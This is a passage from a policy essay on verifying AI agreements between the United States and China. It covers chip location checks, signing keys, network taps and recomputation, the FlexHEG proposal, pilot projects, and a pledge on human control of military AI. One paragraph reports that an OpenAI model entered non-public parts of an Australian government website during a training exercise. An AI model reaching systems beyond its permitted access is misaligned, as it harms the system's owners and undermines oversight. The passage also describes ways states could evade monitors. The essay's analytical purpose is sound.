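CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at Georgetown University, is the fullest assessment of the idea. They compared physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation, based on whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria.

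In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip of *t* seconds means that the chip is at most

*d* = 200,000 × *t* / 2 kilometres away.

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 km from Singapore, would take at least about 45 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fibre. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the estimate, so the method can often identify a country but not a building, and it would not reliably distinguish Hong Kong from neighbouring Shenzhen.

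Feldgoise and colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. The researchers describe the cost of a ping-based system as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS's older *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that setting up a software-only scheme and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. CSET's preferred system would also need central reporting and physical inspections to follow up leads, so it would presumably cost more.

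Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Location checks would help export enforcement to a limited extent by giving investigators leads and forcing smugglers to spend money on evasion, though Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling this would deter. CSET warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

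One of those shortcomings is that the signing key could be stolen. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting the key the main security problem, because anyone who extracts it can fake the chip's location. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by its physical peculiarities instead of a key. They re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. Pings also cannot find chips that are switched off. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, adds that verifiers can see little of what happens to chips in transit or storage.

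Even a correct location may not reveal a violation. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might serve an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. McGuire describes a suspected case involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company that allegedly diverted chips to China. Megaspeed received billions of dollars' worth of AI chips without an export licence because on paper it was not Chinese. Some of its chips could have passed every location check while being used by a Chinese customer.

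For an AI treaty, location checks would be most useful for confirming that declared chips are still in the declared country. They could also expose some relayed reports, since a machine on another continent cannot answer quickly enough. Matching a report to a particular data centre would usually require inspectors.

### Keys under foreign law

China would have good reason to reject a treaty that relied on keys issued by American companies. A US agency that gained the power to sign as NVIDIA could hide an American violation. It could also fabricate a Chinese one by signing a report that described forbidden software on a chip known to be in China. China would deny it, and other states would have no technical way to tell who was lying. Gloria Z thinks relying only on hardware companies from one country is probably unacceptable.

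One answer is that a company caught helping its government in this way would lose customers worldwide, so it has a strong incentive to refuse. But a secret legal order might force it to help, and it might never be caught.

A better answer is to ensure that the company never has the key. Gloria Z mentions physically unclonable functions, which are circuits whose output depends on tiny manufacturing variations. They can give each chip a secret that nobody chose or recorded. The company would still have to register the matching public key, and a dishonest company could register keys that belonged to no chip. Both states would therefore need to watch the registration, and they would need evidence that the circuit had no hidden way to reveal its secret. This approach would greatly reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

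### From monitoring a chip to disabling it

A state might accept foreign monitoring in principle but fear that it could turn into foreign control of its chips. The program that reports a chip's location typically has privileged access to the hardware and receives updates from the manufacturer. Anyone who can update it can probably also make the chip slow down or stop. Foster's original plan openly combined location reporting with the ability to disable chips, and some treaty proposals include chips that refuse non-compliant work. If a country's banks, hospitals and army ran on such chips, the other side could put pressure on it just by threatening to disable them. The country would be most vulnerable in a crisis, when an agreement on AI would also be under the greatest strain.

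Supporters of monitoring can reply that observing a chip does not require the ability to control it. To answer a ping, a chip only has to sign a challenge. The host state could insist on reading the monitoring program, freezing it, and approving every update itself. To confirm that the chips did not need permission to work, it could also run a cluster for months with no outside connection. A treaty could require that a failed check have no effect on the chip's operation.

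That reply is convincing for a small, published monitoring program, but much less so for a GPU's other firmware, most of which is secret. A test without an outside connection cannot reveal a switch that is waiting for a particular signal, so buyers cannot check NVIDIA's assurance that no such switch exists.

### Military and commercial secrets

Location reports could expose secrets even if they contain nothing about what the chips are computing. A rival that receives regular reports from every chip can count the chips and see where a build-up is happening or when a cluster moves. This information could help the rival choose military targets or work out the size of a company's upcoming product. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) therefore lists protection for chip owners' data and designs among the problems that still need work.

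The best reply to concerns about what pings reveal is that they reveal less than most alternatives. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that delay-based checks show neither a chip's exact position nor the data it is processing. Scher and Thiergart see two advantages in such checks: they may disclose only a general location, and they do not require access to the building. A human inspector would see far more. A neutral body could also receive the reports and tell the other state only whether the totals matched the declaration.

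Coarse location data would probably be acceptable for commercial data centres, but for military ones even a rough location might be too much to disclose. If a treaty exempted military data centres, a state could move forbidden training there. Better cryptography cannot resolve this conflict, so the two governments would have to decide how much military computing they were prepared to leave unchecked.

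### Who carries the burden

The Chip Security Act would apply to exported chips, and Fleet Intelligence will be compulsory only for certain foreign companies. An American company that uses the same GPU in Texas would face neither requirement. CSET recommends that a trusted third party run the servers for a ping-based system to avoid conflicts of interest, but the Commerce Department would certify that party. A buyer state could fairly object that the supplier would observe it permanently while accepting no observation itself. The countries affected include some that are not rivals. McGuire notes that in November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

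This is a fair criticism of export controls as a model for a treaty, because they exist to preserve an advantage. A treaty could apply the same checks to domestic and exported chips, and it could burden manufacturing states more heavily, since they would have to open factories and designs to inspection. Scher and Thiergart also see a benefit in export controls, because fewer governments have to cooperate for verification to work if AI computing stays concentrated in a few countries. But this concentration keeps other states dependent, and dependence made China suspicious of the H20.

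### Chips with Chinese roots of trust

China already has alternatives to Intel and AMD. The Chinese company Hygon makes server processors based on a design it licensed from AMD. Its confidential virtual machines, called CSV, work much like AMD's, but their certificates lead back to Hygon's own root key. They can also use Chinese national standards for encryption and signatures. Huawei's server processors use TrustZone, a TEE technology from the British company Arm. Huawei also makes Ascend chips for AI, and its researchers have published a design for confidential computing on them. Tencent offers confidential virtual machines to its cloud customers.

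A Chinese root of trust would let China protect its own data without relying on American keys, but it would do little to convince the United States that China was obeying a treaty. If the Chinese government could compel Huawei or Hygon to sign a false report, it could fake compliance without tampering with any chips.

| Chips and where they are | State doing the checking | Side that could put pressure on the key holder | Main risk |
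|---|---|---|---|
| American chips in China | United States | Verifier | China tampers with the hardware; the United States fabricates a violation |
| American chips in the United States | China | Prover | The United States forges reports |
| Chinese chips in China | United States | Prover | China forges reports |
| Chinese chips in the United States | China | Verifier | The United States tampers with the hardware; China fabricates a violation |

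The first and last arrangements are better for a verifier because the prover would have to attack the chips to cheat. The last hardly exists today, and the first is becoming less common as China replaces American chips. If both countries eventually run their AI on domestic hardware, each will receive reports signed by companies under the other's control, and neither should accept them without other evidence. The reports would be worth less, though negotiations might be easier because both countries would face the same burden.

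### Open designs, several signers and shared factories

Publishing the design of the root of trust would let both states examine it. OpenTitan, which Google started, is an open design for a small security chip. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is an open design for a security block that manufacturers can build into a larger processor. Some Chromebooks already contain open security hardware. Gloria Z was pessimistic about such projects before seeing how many companies supported them. Gloria Z now argues that security components shared by parties who distrust one another tend to become public goods, as encryption methods did.

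This is a promising remedy for design flaws and deliberate backdoors in one small part of the chip. American and Chinese manufacturers could use the same block, so each side's experts would already know how the other's reports were produced. But an open design does not prove that a factory followed it or that nobody copied the keys. The rest of the GPU's design would also remain secret, including the parts that do the computing.

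Several independent signers would make forgery harder. Suppose a report counts only if an American and a Chinese component both sign it, and suppose that each has a 20% chance of being compromised, independently of the other (invented figures). The chance that a cheat controls both is

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

If both components see the same secrets, the chance that at least one can leak them is

1 − 0.8² = 36%.

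The method therefore helps most with information that neither state minds sharing. Each signer has to observe the work for itself. If a Chinese component countersigned whatever NVIDIA's GPU reported, its signature would prove only that the GPU had sent the message. Running important tests on TEEs from both countries, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest, would meet this condition at roughly twice the cost. Requiring two signatures would also let either side make an honest state appear not to comply by withholding its signature, so the agreement would need a procedure for missing signatures.

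Joint inspection of manufacturing could help check whether finished chips match their published design. Scher and Thiergart think the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, starting at the fabrication plants. Inspectors from both states could count chips, watch the registration of keys, and compare randomly chosen finished chips with the published design. But as Gloria Z observes, access to a factory means trusting the inspector instead of the manufacturer. A third country would have to trust the inspectors' report.

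Politics is a larger obstacle. The most advanced AI chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, so even who may authorise an inspection would be contentious. The United States is also trying to keep chipmaking technology from China. The MATCH Act would ban exports to China of a whole class of chipmaking machines made by the Dutch company ASML, and a Congress that supports this is unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors into a leading factory. China would have similar reasons to keep Americans out of its own plants, where they could learn how advanced its chip industry is and which restricted machines it uses.

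The two states might find it easier to inspect the manufacture of a smaller device, such as a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks what it does. Scher and Thiergart describe one that could, for example, compare the contents of the chip's memory with a declared workload. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. An older factory could probably make such a processor from an open design, without exposing either country's best technology. However, some versions would come in an enclosure that destroys the AI chip if it detects tampering, and it would be hard to persuade a government that already fears a kill switch to accept them.

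## Monitoring AI data centres without trusting their chips

A verifier could avoid the dispute over who controls AI chips by checking the data that enter and leave the chips instead of the chips' reports about themselves. The most complete public design of this kind is in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft that MIRI published in 2026.

Cankaya assumes that the prover's government and companies may all work together to cheat, and that the verifier's may work together to steal the prover's secrets. Neither state can then trust a processor that the other could have altered. Inspection would not solve this, because researchers have changed how a chip behaves by altering only the chemical impurities in its silicon, which is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya also does not base the system on TEEs, because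 their makers would have to resist foreign governments and their own. In this design, each state relies only on its own processors. Both must trust only simple parts such as an optical splitter, in which fused strands of glass send the light from one fibre into two. An inspector can check a splitter with a microscope.

The design also assumes that a cheat wants to stay undetected. Following the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, Cankaya argues that cheating does not pay if

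*p* × *C* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *C* is the cost of getting caught and *G* is the gain from cheating. If exposure would cost a state ten times what it hoped to gain, any detection chance above 10% is enough to deter it. This is a much easier standard to meet than stopping every attack. But it offers little protection against a state that expects a decisive lead from cheating, or one that is about to leave the agreement anyway.

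### One request, from server to verdict

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a letter. The chatbot's model runs in a pod, a group of up to a few hundred AI chips that exchange huge amounts of data over fast internal links. A slower connection to the outside world carries the letter and the summary, mixed with other people's requests, file transfers and engineers' logins. Guards, cameras and sensors watch for any other route in or out.

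A splitter on this connection sends a copy of the traffic to the verifier's network tap, which hashes it in small groups of packets. The tap runs no software and does not interpret what it copies, so there is very little to attack. Both states receive the hashes, which commit the prover to the exact data. The prover recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap has sent out nothing else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a version in which processors that treat one another as untrusted double-check the hashes.

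A malicious tap might still hide information in the timing or brightness of its signal, as a sender could in the signatures that Simmons studied. The prover therefore passes the signal through its own relay, which converts the light to an electrical signal and back, then sends the hashes on in batches or at random times. Another splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to the verifier's device, which checks that the relay has not changed the hashes.

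The prover stores the traffic and keeps a list of what it contains, such as "hashes 5,001 to 5,040 are one request and its answer". Weeks later, the verifier picks those hashes at random. The challenge travels over a one-way link into an auditing environment, an isolated set of computers inside the prover's data centre. The prover must supply the original letter and summary, along with technical details of how its chips ran the model. If the data are missing or do not match the hashes, the prover fails the check.

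The auditing environment then repeats the work. The prover, the verifier and a third party each have a computer there that they trust, built from separately sourced parts. These computers are too simple to run a large AI model, so each sends the letter to a more powerful, untrusted machine to be summarised again. The trusted computer does not send the summary that the prover claims the model wrote, so the powerful machine cannot fake a match. The trusted computer then compares the two summaries.

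Further software checks whether the work broke a rule, for example by using an unapproved model. Some rules concern what people use a model for, and checking those may require another AI model. The auditing environment is a kind of information barrier. If the three trusted computers agree, they release a result to both states, which could be just the hashes the verifier had challenged if nothing is wrong, or the hashes of the suspicious data if something is.

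If the computers disagree, no result is released and the two states investigate. A verifier could make its computer disagree on purpose, and each such fault could leak one bit of information, so the states would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

### Catching hidden work by its results

Network taps also partly address undeclared computation, even though they do not count a chip's operations. A secret training run inside the pod is of little use if its results never get out. Everything that leaves the pod should be reproducible from what came in and an approved model. If the prover served a secretly trained model from the pod, the model's answers would not match the recomputation.

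This works only if the verifier can explain nearly all the outgoing traffic, and Cankaya does not know how feasible that is. Much of the traffic on such connections has nothing to do with running models. Recomputing a model's answers cannot account for an engineer's login session, for example. AI agents that use the internet create a further problem, which is serious now that agents do so much of the work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model with access to outside tools could move data in and out in ways that may be impossible to verify.

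The verifier needs to check only a small sample. As with random inspections of servers, the number of checks depends on how common violations are, not on how much work there is. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95% confident that the violation rate is no more than 0.1%. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day. If 100 of those GPUs only produced zero-knowledge proofs, at zkLLM's speed, they could cover about 11,000 requests a day, or one in 1.6 million. A day without a failed proof would rule out, with the same confidence, a violation rate above 0.028%.

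That rate would still allow nearly 5 million forbidden requests a day. Over a year, the same GPUs could check about 4 million requests and lower the limit to less than 0.0001%. Sampling is therefore good at exposing persistent cheating, but it would almost certainly miss a single dangerous request. The calculation assumes a 13-billion-parameter model. For a model 100 times as large, the prover would need ten times as many GPUs to produce the same number of proofs.

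The working draft describes zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback that could one day replace the auditing environment. In a later note, Cankaya calls the draft outdated because it underestimated how soon such proofs would be usable. Cankaya also mentions promising ways to collect evidence that are less invasive than network taps.

### Two routes to verifiable confidential computing

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues proposed a similar division between collecting evidence and judging it. Their goal, which they call verifiable confidential computing, is to let a prover keep its work secret but later prove exactly what it did. The prover's data centre produces commitments to its code, data and results. The prover later sends selected data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that the two states jointly build and guard. Machines there check that the data match the commitments, run the verifier's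 secret tests, release only the test results and delete the data.

They describe two ways to produce the commitments. One uses the confidential computing features that some leading AI chips already have, so states could introduce it quickly. The other uses network hardware similar to Cankaya's taps. Both assume that inspectors examine all the hardware and that monitoring continues afterwards, so an attestation report from an unguarded building would not be enough for either.

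Harack and colleagues estimate that off-chip devices could be developed and deployed in as little as several months with focused work. They expect states could verify rules on data-centre computing at scale after a few years of intense effort. New features inside AI chips would take several years just to reach a meaningful share of the chips in use. Harack and colleagues give no price for the network version and say its difficulty, cost and deployment time all need more research. Cankaya sets a target of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. This target reflects what Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept and is not an estimate of what the system would cost. For Baker and colleagues' example of 4 million GPUs costing $120 billion, 1% would be $1.2 billion.

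The two designs also differ in where the checking happens. Cankaya prefers to keep all confidential data inside the prover's building, which a government would probably find easier to accept than sending encrypted copies elsewhere. But every monitored data centre would then need its own auditing environment, and secrets could leak from any of them.

Harack and colleagues also suggest locking a newly trained model with keys from both states until it passes its checks. A prover that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the model would have a strong reason to cooperate. But the verifier could refuse to release its key, so the prover might object to the lock as strongly as to chips that need foreign licences.

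### FlexHEG

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), which James Petrie and others proposed in 2024, would put a trusted secure processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would run code that enforced agreed rules. Harack and colleagues point out that this would let states monitor older GPUs that lack attestation features. For large models, they think the enclosure might have to hold a whole pod.

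FlexHEG can be stricter than a network tap, because the secure processor could block forbidden work instead of only recording it. The processor could also be much simpler than a GPU and so easier to inspect. But both states would have to trust it, and Cankaya recommends that researchers give low priority to general-purpose processors that two rivals could both trust. The long struggle to build a trusted warhead detector supports this caution. Harack and colleagues regard FlexHEG as more speculative than using existing confidential computing.

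### The Amodo and Lucid pilots

Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system with network taps on a rack of NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The system uses DiFR, which recomputes a model's answers and tests whether any differences are small enough to come from rounding. Amodo has not announced any results from the complete system.

The start-up Lucid Computing is taking a broader approach. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute. The first version adds monitoring equipment to two servers, each with eight H100 GPUs, while the servers continue to do ordinary work. Lucid wants to verify where the servers are, what they are used for and which model they have loaded.

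Lucid's system uses attestation. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) in the processors and GPUs report which software and model are running. A separate board checks the server's firmware before the server starts, and signs power readings. A special network card limits and measures traffic without storing its contents. Another machine compares all this evidence with a signed list of declared jobs. If one source is false, the others may contradict it.

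The institute's red team will try to defeat the system by forging attestation reports, falsifying power readings, sending hidden traffic and tampering with the hardware. The team writes its own test plan, which Lucid does not see in advance. Lucid and the institute have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails, though Lucid has not reported any yet. This arrangement is valuable because a company testing its own product has an incentive to choose attacks that the product can withstand.

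Lucid aims to estimate computation from power use with an error of no more than 10%. That would be enough to show that a supposedly idle server was busy, but not to detect unreported computation amounting to 1% of the total. Lucid says that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also relays Amodo's assessment that the security of recomputing machines, the secure installation of taps, and physical security are all behind schedule, and that adversarial testing of recomputation has not begun. Harack and colleagues' estimate of "several months" may therefore be realistic for a single device but looks optimistic for a complete system.

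### Results that do not match exactly

Recomputation is difficult because two runs of the same model can give slightly different results even when nobody cheats. Chips keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

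AI chips add thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software, how the operator divides the work between chips and how many requests the chips handle together. Cankaya argues that a prover can easily record these details, since only the number of requests changes from moment to moment during inference. The recomputing machine could then add the numbers in the same order, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a small model, using software not yet designed for speed.

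Large commercial systems will be harder to check, because a single unpredictable component can prevent an exact match, and any update can introduce such a component. Training is also harder to check than inference, because each step depends on the state left by the previous one. The overhead of making training repeatable may be tolerable, though. The AI company Thinking Machines has reportedly put it at about 5%.

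If exact matching proves impractical, the verifier could accept small differences, but a cheat could then hide data in them. This matters because of reinforcement learning. A developer could secretly generate training examples on monitored chips, smuggle them out inside ordinary answers and use them to train a model elsewhere. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* lists three measures, any one of which would probably make training infeasible with current methods:

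- recomputation strict enough to reduce the capacity for hidden data below 0.01%
- proof that accounts for more than 95% of the chips' computation or memory
- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, before anyone can copy out a newly trained model

The prover proves that it has wiped a machine by filling the memory with random data and answering challenges about that data. Cankaya expects this to take tens of minutes for a pod's fast memory and hours for its storage drives. Amodo's first test took about 24 hours for one rack and apparently left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, so wiping every few minutes is a long way off. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, no known prototype reaches any of the three thresholds.

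### Encryption, leaks and false alarms

A tap still works on encrypted traffic, because a hash of encrypted data is still a commitment to that data. But the auditing environment needs the key to check the contents. Harack and colleagues advise against revealing a chip's permanent key, because the owner's security depends on it. They suggest that each job might use a separate temporary key, which the prover could reveal to the auditing machines without exposing anything else.

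A prover could also try to send data around the tap, for instance by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks that filters, enclosures and jamming could realistically keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second, but not eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, copying a model with a trillion weights of 8 bits each would take

8 × 10¹² / 10³ = 8 × 10⁹ seconds,

or about 250 years. The auditing environment needs much stricter protection, because the verifier's own computer handles the prover's secrets there and even a few leaked bits could matter. It might fill only three server racks, though, so it would be much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

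A faulty chip or a software bug could make a check fail even when nobody is cheating. If one honest check in 100,000 failed (an invented figure), a verifier making 11,000 checks a day would get a false alarm about every nine days. Treating every failed check as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, but dismissing failures would give a cheating state an excuse. Cankaya wants the two states to measure the normal failure rate beforehand and agree on how to investigate. That is sensible, but the draft leaves the investigation procedure undecided. AI inspectors that judge the purpose of a request would also probably make many more mistakes than a comparison of hashes.

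### Building enough trusted devices

Network taps are sold commercially. Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt exchange network. A treaty would need taps that also hash traffic at full speed without software, and Cankaya knows of no commercial product that does this. It would also need a device that removes hidden messages from packet headers and timing. Researchers at Rice University have built one on a reprogrammable switch, but Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably require a version that can't be reprogrammed, which nobody has built. Power-line filters that meet military standards exist, but manufacturers make them in small numbers and mostly assemble and test them by hand.

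The number of taps could be manageable for inference. A data centre with 100,000 chips in pods of 200 would have 500 pods, each with its own monitored connection. Someone trustworthy would still have to install every tap and confirm that no other cable bypassed it. Lucid considers the hardest parts of scaling up to be the number of taps and making sure they are installed correctly.

Monitoring training is harder because a large run spreads across many pods, which constantly exchange data over very fast links. The verifier could treat the whole cluster as one unit and tap only its outer connections, but it would then have to recompute much larger pieces of work. It could instead tap the links between pods and record random samples. Amodo is still studying whether splitters will work on links that fast.

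### Sensors, inspectors and informants

Power meters are easier to install than network taps but provide much weaker evidence. Harack and colleagues say that even detailed power readings from inside a data centre cannot reliably identify the type of work, and an operator can deliberately alter the pattern of power use. Very frequent readings could also leak data from the chips. Less detailed readings are safer and can still indicate roughly how much computing is happening. At the scale of a national electricity grid, they could help reveal an undeclared data centre. Cameras, microphones and vibration sensors could detect tampering without recording what the chips compute.

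For military computing, Harack and colleagues suggest building small data centres in shipping containers, though they call the idea highly speculative. Both states would inspect and seal each container before the owner moved it to a secret location, and it would continue to send evidence through the owner's network. The sensor data might reveal the location, and repairs could mean bringing the container back for another inspection.

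Besides network taps and sensors, Baker and colleagues include whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work among their layers. These human sources are especially important for finding hidden data centres. A secret cluster of thousands of chips needs builders, engineers and electricity suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. Intelligence agencies can also look for unexplained construction or chip purchases.

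Harack and colleagues think that states could set up schemes based on personnel fairly quickly, but they advise against relying on them alone. An engineer may know only a small part of a project, and a government can threaten staff or coach them before an interview. Interviews could also reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement. This evidence is useful mainly because a cheat would have to keep many people quiet as well as deceive the equipment.

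### Attestation alongside other evidence

Attestation could provide a first check while states are still building and installing taps. Many AI chips can already produce attestation reports, so a verifier could request them at little cost and send inspectors wherever reports were missing, were invalid or contradicted the declarations. A valid report would not rule out cheating by a determined state.

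Confidential computing could be more reliable on the machines that do the recomputing. In Harack and colleagues' neutral data centre, it would keep the prover's data and the verifier's tests secret while the machines compared them. Both states would guard the building, so neither could easily carry out a physical attack such as DDRop. This use is also closer to what Intel, AMD and NVIDIA designed the technology to do. Cankaya's auditing environment would not need confidential computing, because each state relies on its own computer.

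Attestation could run on the monitored chips in parallel with network taps. Harack and colleagues favour exploring this combination because the two methods have different roots of trust. The methods are not fully independent, however, because both depend on the physical security of the server room. Someone with unobserved access to the room could tamper with the processors and run a cable around the tap on the same visit.

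## The US–China AI talks and the pledge on military AI

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to the American side, they had also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions. They had not agreed on any limit that included a way to verify it.

### What the two governments agreed

The talks grew out of a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* ranks the planned discussion of AI safety among the meeting's most important results. It adds that rivalry over chips, markets and military AI leaves the discussion vulnerable to worries about access and verification. Teams from the two countries discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams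 hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington.

After the visit, each government published its own list of results. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American list, in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has a nearly identical passage, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but it uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" in place of AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on that term, but the Chinese text doesn't use it. The difference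 hardly matters in a promise to talk, but in a treaty the definition of the technology would decide which systems a verifier could ask about.

Neither passage provides for verification, and so far they contain little to verify. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the Chinese statement gave few details.

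As of 17 November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would count, or what a government should do after receiving an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the November talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary listed neither. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither the Chinese account of their meeting nor Bessent's mentions a separate session of the dialogue.

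### Evidence to support an incident alert

The incident channel depends on each government reporting honestly on its own country's AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board has warned that outsiders still have to check what AI developers report about themselves.

Attestation might make some alerts more believable. OpenAI has disclosed that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. It found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. Christopher LaRoche, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, worries that a government could mistake a technical event like this for an attack. If an American model entered a Chinese government system in the same way, signed execution records could show which model was running, in which software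 and with which instructions, and so support the American explanation that it was an accident.

The records could not settle the question, because a government could disguise an attack as a training exercise and hand over accurate records of the exercise. The company's records would be more convincing if it had given their hashes to a neutral body before anyone noticed the intrusion, because it would have had less opportunity to choose which records to show.

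### Three versions of the military pledge

Bessent described the military pledge in a television interview on 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes three versions of it: that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

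The three versions set different rules. If a general approved an air campaign on Monday and an AI system then chose every target for a month, the campaign would comply with the third version and break the first. None of the three defines "major" or "involved".

The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions or a pledge. No joint text exists that could hold either side to Bessent's description, though China may well accept it. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden made a narrower but clearer statement,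 affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Bessent also said that competition between the two countries over AI would not affect the pledge. That seems doubtful, because if automated decisions are faster, a state that suspects its rival of removing humans from its decisions has a reason to do the same. The pledge would be more stable if each side could verify that the other was keeping it.

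### What a signed report could show about a command system

A command system could use an AI model to recommend targets and an approval program to hold each recommendation until an officer signs it with a personal key. The weapon would accept only signed orders. If the approval program ran in a TEE, an attestation report could identify it by its hash. Auditors who had read its code could then confirm that it passes on no order without a signature. Signed execution records could also link each order to the recommendation, the officer's key and the time of approval.

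This would be useful evidence that the machine loaded software that included the approval step, but much weaker evidence that a human made the decision. The record shows only that someone or something used the officer's key, which another program might hold.

Even if a person did press the button, the record cannot prove that the person exercised any judgement. Its timestamps could sometimes show that real judgement was very unlikely, for example if an officer approved 240 recommendations in an hour, which leaves 15 seconds for each. Longer gaps between approvals would not prove that the officer exercised judgement, because an officer who waits five minutes may still approve whatever the model suggests.

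The verifier would also need to know about every other system that could give orders, because another headquarters might use a version with no approval step, or the weapon might accept orders by a second route. The pledge is a negative claim, and Harack and colleagues list the unequal burden of proof for such claims among the main difficulties of verifying AI agreements. No number of valid reports could prove that no autonomous system exists, although a single autonomous attack would disprove the claim.

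A state could also run the approved software for years and then replace it in a crisis, which might take minutes if the other version was ready. At best, the verifier would notice that the reports had changed or stopped. By then it would probably be too late to investigate, and the other state might treat the missing reports as a sign of an imminent attack.

### Why states would refuse to attest classified systems

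A rival's experts would have to read an approval program's code to judge it. They might learn how the system selects targets, which sensors it relies on and how long an order takes to reach a weapon. They might also find flaws and save them to exploit in a war.

The reports would be sensitive even without the code. Their number could indicate how many command posts a state has, and a sudden software update could suggest that it was preparing for something. Regular messages from a classified network to a rival also create a connection that somebody might exploit, and they could hide information, as Simmons found with signatures. An enemy that knew exactly where human approval happens could try to paralyse the weapons by first attacking the officers who give it or their communications.

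The root of trust is also a problem. Neither military would let the other supply the chips in its command systems, so each would sign its reports with keys it controlled, and the other side would have little reason to believe those reports.

An information barrier might protect some of these secrets, and Lawfare suggests a similar approach in software for a US–China treaty. An agreed program could examine the command software and report only whether every order has to pass through the approval step. Both sides would still need access to the weapons to know that they contained the examined software. States have not yet used information barriers in real warhead inspections.

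Verification is even harder for weapons that move. Harack and colleagues conclude that detailed regulation of mobile devices that use AI faces severe political challenges in areas as sensitive as weapons. For the foreseeable future, the pledge will probably have to depend on intelligence gathering, contact between the two militaries, and each government's interest in controlling its forces.

Attestation could serve that last interest without involving a foreign verifier, though it would then prove nothing to the other side. A president or a central military commission could require their own command systems to prove which software they are running. This would help a government that meant to keep the pledge ensure that no contractor or ambitious commander had removed the approval step.

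### Why large training runs are easier to check

A limit on civilian training runs has several advantages over the military pledge, at least if the limit is high.

| Feature | Military command system | Large civilian training run |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed | Perhaps one server | Thousands of AI chips |
| Time needed to break the rule | Minutes, if other software is ready | Usually weeks or months |
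| Signs visible from outside | Few | Buildings, power use, chip purchases |
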